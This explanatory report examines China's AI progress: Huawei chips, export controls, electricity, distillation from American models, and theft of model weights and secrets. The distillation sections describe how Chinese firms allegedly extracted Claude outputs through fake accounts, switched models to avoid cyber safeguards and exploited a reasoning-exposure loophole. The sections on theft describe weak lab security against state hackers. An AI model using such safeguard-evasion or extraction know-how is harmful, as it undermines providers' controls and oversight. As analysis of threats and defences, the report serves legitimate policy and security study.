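Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek delayed a new model that same month after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which government officials had encouraged it to use. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers but still could not complete a training run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* has since reported that Chinese chips are beginning to power some training runs.

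Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips, citing people familiar with the matter. They said success would show that Chinese chips can train a frontier model at scale, which implies that nobody has yet shown this. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that the latest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. He inferred this from outside the companies, and Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites only his post on X for the claim.

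The lack of a flagship model trained on Chinese chips is limited evidence that they can't train one, because a laboratory that can get Nvidia chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's. Huawei is also strong at building large systems. It plans to ship one later in 2026 that links 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. This comparison overstates Huawei's advantage, because any two chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's system share connections. Even so, Huawei's system could suit models made of many separate parts, if engineers can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. With enough engineering effort, Chinese companies will probably train a large model on Chinese chips. They will find it much harder to get enough chips to do so often while also running experiments and serving users.

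### Do export controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Some critics argue that US export controls are building up the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and Chinese laboratories had no good reason to buy from Huawei. Now Huawei has customers with no alternative. They find faults in its chips and software, and Huawei fixes them, which makes the next chip easier to use. Nvidia's software improved in much the same way as the company worked with American laboratories.

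According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China is the only country with a credible path to high self-sufficiency from raw materials to finished devices. After visiting China's main AI conference, Graylin (2026) called the compute shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis" in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued for selling China more chips to keep Chinese developers on American technology, though his company would profit from those sales.

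Supporters of the controls can answer that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so sending it more would do little until it can get more memory. They can also argue that Beijing wants self-sufficiency anyway, since it discouraged purchases of the H200 when Washington allowed them. This second argument is weaker, because years of American restrictions are one reason Beijing doesn't want to depend on Nvidia.

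The effect of US export controls therefore depends on what they restrict. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on memory and chip-making machines limits how many of them it can supply. AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if the US enforces the controls strictly and extends them to key equipment and parts. These dates are guesses, but they fit what has happened to Huawei so far. Restrictions on memory and machines are holding back its output in the 2020s, and the demand created by the chip bans may help it more in the 2030s.

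Companies also look for methods that the controls don't block. Huawei plans to start stacking processor dies in its AI chips in 2030, to fit more transistors into the same area without finer circuits. Many of the machines for joining the dies are still legal to export to China. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. However, stacking large, hot AI processors is much harder than stacking phone chips. Nvidia also plans to do it two years before Huawei, with denser dies.

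### What electricity can make up for

China has about 3,400 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly two and a half times as much as the United States, and added about 370 gigawatts in 2024, according to the University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026). This capacity helps China compensate for inferior chips. If a Chinese data centre needs three times as many chips as an American one for the same work, it will probably use more power, but China can supply it. Government policy also steers training to western provinces, where renewable electricity is cheap and plentiful.

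But spare electricity can't replace missing chips. If each of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 draws a kilowatt, which is probably a high estimate, together they will need 1.5 gigawatts, or about 0.4% of the generating capacity China added in 2024. Cooling would add to that, and solar panels and wind turbines don't run all the time, but the supply of memory will clearly limit Huawei long before the supply of electricity does.

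Electricity could help China more by holding America back. Morgan Stanley forecasts that the United States will be 47 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Rhodium Group calls energy the main limit on new data centres outside China. AI Futures Project thinks the US will probably find enough power to avoid a serious bottleneck until 2028. It expects power to favour China more in the 2030s, when Chinese factories may also be making many more chips.

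## How much do Chinese models gain by training on the outputs of American ones?

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may let Chinese developers reach a given level of capability with several times less compute. The evidence is patchy, though, and nobody has published a measurement of the gain for a leading Chinese model. Distillation helps most with reasoning, coding and tool use, which American companies teach through expensive reinforcement learning. Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges between five Chinese companies and its Claude models from March to July 2026. It says it has since cut the flow of the most valuable data by at least 90%.

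### Why finished solutions are cheap

In reinforcement learning, a developer pays mostly for failed attempts. To use invented numbers, suppose a model solves a hard mathematics problem once in 200 tries, and each try takes 10,000 tokens. The developer must generate about two million tokens to get one correct solution. Once training has raised the model's success rate to 80%, a correct solution takes only about 12,500 tokens. A competitor who buys answers from the trained model pays only for those 12,500 tokens, so it would rather buy solutions than find them by trial and error.

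A model also learns more from a worked solution than from a score. A score shows only whether the whole attempt succeeded, while a solution gives the model a target for every token. The difference is greatest on problems the model almost never solves. With DeepSeek's GRPO method, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If it solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, all the attempts in a group of 64 will fail about 73% of the time. Training first on a teacher's solutions may raise the success rate enough for the model to learn from its own attempts. Distillation can therefore also reduce the compute needed for later reinforcement learning.

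In the original technique, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student sees more than the teacher's words. At each position the teacher gives every possible next token a probability, and the student learns to match the whole list by minimising

*L* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*),

where *p*(*v*) is the probability that the teacher gives to token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the teacher gives "therefore" 60%, "but" 30% and "because" 10%, the student learns from all three numbers at once.

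Customers of a model like Claude receive only its text, so they can't train a student model to match the probabilities it assigns to each possible token. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, says the practice is better described as training on synthetic data. The student minimises −log *q*(*w*), where *q*(*w*) is the probability it gives to *w*, the token the teacher wrote. Over many samples this teaches the student much the same thing, because the teacher writes each token about as often as its probabilities predict, but the student needs more examples.

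Buying answers also helps Chinese developers get around the chip shortage, because the American model runs on its owner's chips. Lambert notes that some laboratories have more money than they can spend on chips for research, and that paying for another company's model is one of the few ways left to get more compute. It is also less risky than building a large cluster, since the developer pays only for what it uses. A former Alibaba engineer made a similar point to Reuters, in a report The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A Chinese team can have an American model answer a difficult question once, then keep the answer and reuse it.

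Some of this use isn't imitation. Lambert says most distillation is fairly mundane work in which a model processes and refines existing data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Z.ai used Claude to write training tasks and score data, and that Alibaba used it to help develop environments for reinforcement learning. This help could matter more than copied answers, because followers often lack good tasks and environments.

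### What a student still has to learn for itself

Distillation can't replace reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that a model has to learn from its own attempts, and that generating them takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. A teacher's solutions show how to continue from the teacher's own steps, but the student will make mistakes the teacher would not have made. If it makes one at 1% of steps, it will make at least one in about 63% of 100-step tasks. A student that has never practised recovering from such mistakes may fail the rest of the task. This is a bigger problem for agents that work for hours than for models that answer one mathematics question.

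A student model also needs enough capacity to hold what it learns, so its developer still has to pre-train a large base model and get the chips to run it for customers. The teacher model's answers don't show how the teacher model's developer designed or trained it. Anthropic says its safeguards against misuse of Claude don't carry over to a distilled model.

Lambert argues that a model trained on another model's outputs can overtake it. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was for a time ahead of its larger Opus model, which he attributes largely to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. He thinks Chinese models are unlikely to overtake the best American ones this way, but he doesn't rule it out. A developer can train on the outputs of several models, keep only the best answers and add training of its own.

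### What the experiments found

The most useful published experiment involved only Chinese models. DeepSeek trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on solutions written by its R1 model. Epoch AI gives the scores on AIME (a hard mathematics competition for American school students), MATH (a benchmark of mostly easier competition problems) and GPQA (the graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
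|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within ten points of R1 on every test. That is more impressive than the second column suggests, because R1 has 671 billion weights in total and uses only some of them for each token, while the Qwen models use all of theirs. Smaller students lost much more on AIME and GPQA than on MATH, so MATH scores alone make distillation into small models look more effective than it is. The 7B model scored 92.8% on MATH but trailed R1 by 24 points on AIME and 22 on GPQA.

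The table doesn't show how the student models performed before distillation. Hindustan Times reports before-and-after scores for one model, from a study published in July 2026. A small model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test. Distillation also takes far less data than pre-training, which requires trillions of tokens for a modern model. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around four billion.

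Epoch AI also converted the students' scores into savings in pre-training compute. The saving was several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. Anson Ho, who wrote the analysis, distrusts figures that vary so much between two tests, so he looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models offer another rough guide, since they are plausibly several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse at recalling facts.

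Ho concludes, without much confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A fourfold cut, for example, would make a tenfold disadvantage in compute equivalent to a 2.5-fold one. He adds that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that he would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its broad abilities.

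The R1 experiment was also an easy case for distillation. R1 shows its full reasoning, which American companies now mostly hide, and the student models were far smaller than a frontier model. The experiment shows that distillation can make a small model much better, but not that it can produce a model close to the best in the world. It does suggest that Chinese developers could keep distilling from Chinese models after a cut-off, losing only the stronger American ones.

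### What American companies allege

Around the time of R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning. It repeated and broadened the charge in a 12 February 2026 memo to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describing "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to TechInformed.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

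Anthropic's September report described far heavier use. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming the May-to-July counts cover all 92 days.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude (Anthropic's count) | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
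| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek had about half as many exchanges as Moonshot in total, but more than three times as many per day. Alibaba accounted for about four-fifths of all the exchanges, and Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

The totals overstate how much training data the companies gained. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. In one ten-day period Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training, but the others only served its customers.

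All these counts come from Anthropic, an interested party, and outsiders cannot check them without its internal records. Anthropic has been vaguer about how much the data helped the Chinese models. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not say precisely how large they were. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected.

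Independent evidence supports the general claim but not the totals. In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. In a 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model further. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

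These are open publications, mostly about small models, so they do not prove that secret campaigns took place. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. That is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because the web contains a lot of text from those models and any developer's pre-training data may include it.

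### Is it theft?

Chinese officials call distillation a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that when the US Commerce Department raised the subject at meetings in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News by the time it published its article, and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters.

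Much of the official reply is true. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method. American academics and small developers have trained on the outputs of commercial models. Lambert says no company took action against them, even though the terms of service had long forbidden using outputs to compete.

Chinese researchers also point out that American companies trained their models on text they took freely from the internet. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this argument, because in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit from authors who accused it of downloading their works from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026).

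Anthropic alleges the use of fake accounts and stolen payment details, and the transfer of customers' private data without their knowledge, as well as training on its models' answers. Distillation is a normal technique, but that does not excuse the other conduct if the allegations are true. Some Chinese developers have asked Beijing's industry regulator for guidance on when ordinary use of a foreign model becomes organised collection of its output.

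US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. He also mentioned the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to the firms on it.

### How much of China's progress does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that Chinese models' lag could almost double without distillation.

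Lambert raised the most detailed doubts, just after Anthropic's February post. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. He agreed that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since Olmo 3 had used only 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage. But he added that training on answers from the wrong model can make a model worse, so each developer has to do research to find out what works. He did not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese laboratories' post-training abilities.

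Lambert's argument from quantity is now much weaker. On the same assumption, the 190 million exchanges in the September report would contain about two to five trillion tokens. The amount of useful data is probably lower, because agents resend much of the same text with each request, but the volume is no longer small. DeepSeek's alleged use in two weeks of July was 80 times the total that Lambert had dismissed in February. Those July exchanges can't explain DeepSeek V4, which was already out in April. His argument that developers must do their own reinforcement learning holds at any volume.

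Z.ai's GLM-5.3 provides some evidence about one skill, building software exploits. It came close to Claude Mythos Preview at this, yet Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil that model, which the general public can't use. According to Anthropic, Z.ai built hacking challenges from public data on software flaws, collected solutions from another American company's best model, and used an older Claude model mainly to grade them. Z.ai had tried Claude Fable first but gave up because of its cyber safeguards.

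If this account is right, the Chinese company Z.ai almost matched an American model whose outputs it could not copy, partly by training on the outputs of other American models. Z.ai also chose the problems and says it gave GLM-5.3 practice on cyber tasks. No published test separates the effect of the copied solutions from that of the practice.

Kimi K3's uneven results also fit the allegations. In February, Anthropic said Moonshot had targeted coding, tool use, data analysis and computer vision. Kimi K3 is strong in coding and tool use but weak in hacking and hard mathematics, which Anthropic did not list. But customers pay for coding and tool use, so Moonshot would have had good reason to concentrate on them anyway.

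ByteDance is the closest thing to a test of how a Chinese company does without distillation. Its founder told staff in July that the company would not use distillation and accepted that this was causing it to fall behind, though he didn't say by how much.

### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

American developers have for some time been making their models harder to copy. Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full transcript, and it can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. In the autumn it tightened these defences, and both Anthropic and OpenAI moved to close a loophole found in August that had exposed their models' hidden reasoning.

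Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) claims that the company's new methods cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic limits how reasoning data can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to detect and block attempts to extract reasoning, and bans or restricts persistent offenders, whom it also charges for blocked requests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so the classifier should rarely block an honest customer.

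Hindustan Times reports that the defences may cost Anthropic about 5% to 7% of its revenue. A company interested only in publicity would be unlikely to turn away so much business, so the effort looks sincere. The claimed reduction may still be inaccurate, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and it describes its own evidence as early. It has also said that the measures may not work for long.

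Anthropic's figure of a tenfold to hundredfold fall covers only reasoning tokens, the working that Claude writes before it answers. Anthropic considers these the most valuable data for distillation, but ordinary answers are still useful.

Coding ability is especially hard to protect from distillation. A company can hide how its model reasoned about a program, but it has to give the customer the program. An agent's commands and their results are often visible too, because the agent works on the customer's computer. A distiller can run the code and keep what passes the tests without seeing the reasoning. Mathematical ability is easier to protect, because a distiller can learn little about how to solve a problem from the final answer alone.

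Distillers can also switch to another company's models. Z.ai's move from Fable to a competitor's model suggests that they will go wherever the safeguards are weakest, so one company's defences may mostly shift distillation to its competitors. Lambert thought in February that stopping distillation completely was almost impossible while the best models remained on sale to outside developers. A company could offer its models only inside its own products, but he expected no leading laboratory to give up the wider market soon.

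Chinese models released since October provide little evidence so far of the new defences' effect, because developers can still use everything they collected earlier. A model released in November may have been trained on months of older data. The only direct sign of an effect is the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which Reuters' source blamed partly on these safeguards. That is weak evidence, since it is a single delay at a company that is also short of chips.

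## What would stolen secrets or stolen models add?

A Chinese developer that stole the weights of an American frontier model would be level with the model's makers on the day of the theft, but the advantage would probably fade within a year or so unless the developer could also build the next model. Nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The theft that courts have examined most closely involved chip designs and software. The best-studied case of stolen research is the Soviet atomic bomb project, where espionage probably saved one and a half to three years.

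### Ideas, designs and weights

A developer that steals a rival's training methods still has to train a model with its own data and chips. Its algorithmic efficiency rises while its compute stays the same, in the terms Pilz and colleagues use. The benefit carries over to every later model. Records of failed experiments may be even more useful to a developer short of compute, because it could avoid repeating them.

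RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes ideas as harder to protect than model weights because they reside in code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of them on. But ideas that leak easily are also less worth stealing. AI Futures Project thinks that rivals in both countries constantly pick up each other's methods, often without espionage. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1-preview with R1 in 4.3 months, without any known theft. To save DeepSeek more than those 4.3 months, a spy would have had to get the method before OpenAI released the model.

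Hardware designs help only a country that can manufacture the hardware. Google relies on TSMC to make its AI chips, and American rules stop TSMC from making such advanced chips for Chinese companies. The software that coordinates thousands of chips may be more useful to China, because Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them.

A thief with a model's weights and the code to run them has the whole finished model, including any abilities its makers keep from customers. Distillation gives less because, as Townsend (2026) explains in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, the distiller still has to train a different model. But stolen weights don't come with the training data, the practice tasks or the experience of the people who made them, and a developer needs all of these to build a successor.

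### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and obtain the best American model on the day its training ends. They would catch up immediately, but they would need chips to run it. American companies keep the sizes of their models secret. If this one had two trillion weights and each took up one byte, a copy would fill 2,000 gigabytes, the memory of 25 H100s. A thousand copies would need 25,000 H100s, or about 1% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimated China had in April 2026. A hacking unit or a research team could start using the model almost at once. Offering it to the whole Chinese economy would take far more chips, and most of China's are already being used to serve customers.

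Meanwhile the American company keeps improving its models. Let *r* be the speed at which the thief improves the stolen model, as a fraction of the leader's speed. After *t* months,

lag = *t* × (1 − *r*).

Without the theft, the Chinese developers would have stayed seven months behind, so the theft stops helping once they are seven months behind again.

| Thief's speed (*r*) | Lag after 3 months | Lag after 7 months | Theft stops helping after |
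|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no improvement) | 3 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 1.5 months | 3.5 months | 14 months |
| 0.8 | 0.6 months | 1.4 months | 35 months |
| 1 (same as the leader) | 0 | 0 | never |

*r* is probably below 1, though nobody knows by how much. Chinese developers already improve about as fast as American ones from several months behind, but they do this partly by fast following. At the front, they would have to find the next advance themselves, and with less compute than the American developers have.

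A stolen model would also help the thief build the next one. OpenAI built 18 months of improvements on a single pre-trained model, so a thief that was good at post-training could keep improving a stolen one for some time. It could train other models on the stolen model's answers without paying for them or losing its accounts, and it would see the hidden reasoning and the probability of every possible next token. It could also use copies of the model to do research. The American company can do all of this too, and it has more chips.

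An AI system good enough to do most AI research might change this calculation. AI Under Heaven argues that if a Chinese laboratory could distil an American system capable of improving itself, Beijing would never need to copy again. The same would apply to stealing one. But compute would still matter. AI Futures Project models a research staff a thousand times larger, made up of AI systems as good as the best human researchers. Progress speeds up only 25-fold in the model because the researchers have to wait for experiments. That figure is only a rough guide, because nobody has observed this situation. If both countries had a system like this, the one with more chips could run more copies and more experiments.

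A thief could also steal every new model. OpenAI and Anthropic together release one every 51 days on average, so keeping up with both would take about seven successful thefts a year, and each attempt would risk discovery. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both research secrets and the weights of finished models but stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it lacks compute. The scenario reflects the project's judgment of what is plausible, and other assumptions about compute would give a different result.

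A short-lived gain in a single dangerous skill may be enough to matter. A state that had stolen Claude Mythos Preview on its release day would have had the model's exploit-building skill four months before Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close, while many of the flaws Mythos could find were still unpatched.

Open-weight models also limit how long stolen weights stay valuable. A country with weak AI developers, such as Russia, can download good Chinese models for free. Stolen American weights would give it an advantage only until an equally good open-weight model appeared, which usually takes less than a year.

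### What is publicly known about AI theft

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding's. Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than two thousand pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. The material described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The department does not list any model weights among what he took.

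While still working for Google, Ding founded a Chinese company called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform as saying "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks such cases, told The Wire China that Ding went on "a marketing spree" for investment. Accounts of the case describe Zhisuan's plans and fundraising, but no working supercomputer.

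In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. That was about twice the top of the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

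Chhabria's descriptions of the theft seem to conflict. His August ruling called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at the sentencing he spoke of a "systematic, brazen effort". The court found that Ding stole from Google but did not find that he did it for the Chinese state. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

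On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, its investor MiraclePlus (a start-up programme), and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected strongly. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the ministry's claim that China's AI achievements have "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets and come from long investment and independent innovation. Ding's case does little to contradict this, because Zhisuan is not one of the companies that make China's leading models. The case also can't show what other thieves may have taken.

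Some other known cases are further from frontier models:

- In February 2026 Washington used a 2022 law against trade-secret theft for the first time. National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains that the main target was Operation Zero, a Russian broker accused of buying hacking tools from a former manager at an American defence contractor.
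- In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the alleged transfer of Samsung's memory-making technology to CXMT, the Chinese company whose memory output limits Huawei's production of AI chips. If the allegation is true, this theft may have done more for Chinese AI than Ding's, because CXMT has factories in which to use what it learned.
- In 2024 the New York Times reported that an intruder had read OpenAI employees' internal discussions of their technology the year before, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI believed that the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

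Model weights have leaked, but no state is known to have been responsible. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Neither was the best model of its time.

### Could a state steal weights unnoticed?

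*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers each should withstand. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, level 4 the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 those states' highest-priority operations. The report lists 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a co-author's company. RAND's 2026 report on research ideas uses a similar five-level scale and lists 44 kinds of attack.

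On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below level 3. If either account is right, neither company has reached the level RAND considers necessary to defend against a capable state's routine operations.

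A successful theft could therefore have happened without anyone outside knowing, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no state has stolen American model weights. Klaus Fuchs, the most important Soviet atomic spy, passed on secrets for more than seven years before British investigators obtained his confession in 1950.

The leading Chinese developers probably don't have the weights of the best American models. Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges between Claude and five Chinese companies in 2026, and a company that already had Claude's weights would have little reason to pay for its answers or risk sanctions over them. This is much weaker evidence about the Chinese state, because an intelligence service might keep a stolen model to itself.

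### How much time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union

Fuchs was a German physicist who had fled to Britain. He joined the British atomic project in 1941 and soon began passing its results to Soviet intelligence. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1945 he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. It included an account of implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium, and explained why a simpler design would not work. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of that bomb, just over four years after the first American test.

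In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and three other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. On those dates, the Soviet lag would have been about five and a half to seven and a half years, so espionage shortened it by between a quarter and nearly a half.

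There is good evidence that Soviet physicists could have built an atomic bomb without stolen secrets. In 1939 and 1940, before any espionage, Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich worked out conditions for a nuclear chain reaction. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that weighed about half as much as its first bomb and was about twice as powerful. Khariton, who had been the chief designer, confirmed in the early 1990s that the first bomb was a copy of an American design, but he pointed to the better Soviet design when former intelligence officers claimed much of the credit. Both sides had reputations to defend, so the 1951 test is better evidence than their recollections.

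Soviet scientists also had to check what the spies sent. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, feared disinformation. Only a few scientists knew where the information came from, and others repeated the calculations and experiments. Stolen ideas can be wrong. Fuchs passed on an early American idea for a hydrogen bomb that turned out not to work, and Soviet physicists pursued a similar design until 1954.

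The shortage of uranium is a strong reason not to credit Fuchs with saving more time. The Soviet Union had little uranium in 1945 and did not start its first plutonium-producing reactor until June 1948. Even with a finished design, it could not build a plutonium bomb until the reactor had made enough plutonium. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, told Khariton that the roughly 100 tonnes of uranium compounds that Soviet teams seized in Germany had saved about a year. A year is a large part of the time that most estimates say all the spies together saved. But intelligence supplied more than a design. In March 1943 Kurchatov wrote that the material from Britain let his scientists skip some laborious stages of research, and it helped draw his attention to plutonium.

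### China's bomb after Soviet help ended

China finished its first atomic bomb after the Soviet Union stopped helping. In October 1957 the Soviet Union had promised China a sample bomb and the technical data to make its own. It refused to deliver them in June 1959 and withdrew its experts in the summer of 1960. China tested an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years after the experts left. It tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, two years and eight months after its first atomic test. The United States had taken more than seven years between the same two steps.

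China had received years of Soviet help with its nuclear weapons program before that help ended in 1960. *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Lewis and Xue Litai, describes Soviet training, designs and equipment, including much of what China needed for the plant at Lanzhou that enriched its uranium. This is close to the cut-off case, because China kept what it had received. Chinese scientists also knew that four other countries had already built nuclear weapons.

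China tested its first atomic bomb 19 years after the United States did. The bomb was still well worth having for a country that wanted to deter an attack, but a language model 19 years behind the leader's would be worth almost nothing to a company trying to sell it.

### Copying computers and chips

In the late 1960s the Soviet government chose to base its main family of computers on IBM's System/360 instead of developing a Soviet design. It mainly wanted to run the many programs already written for IBM's machines. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed some of the best Soviet computers, opposed the decision. IBM had begun delivering the System/360 in 1965. The first Soviet-bloc copies went into production in about 1972, when IBM was already selling its successor, the System/370. Soviet-bloc engineers then began copying that too.

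Soviet officials made much the same choice with chips. AI Under Heaven repeats a story from Chris Miller's *Chip War* in which a Soviet official gives engineers a smuggled Texas-made microchip and orders them to copy it "without any deviations". Miller argues that this policy doomed the Soviet Union to second place. By the time its factories could make a chip, American companies were selling a better one. A finished chip also reveals little about the pure materials, precise machines and practical experience needed to reliably produce millions of copies.

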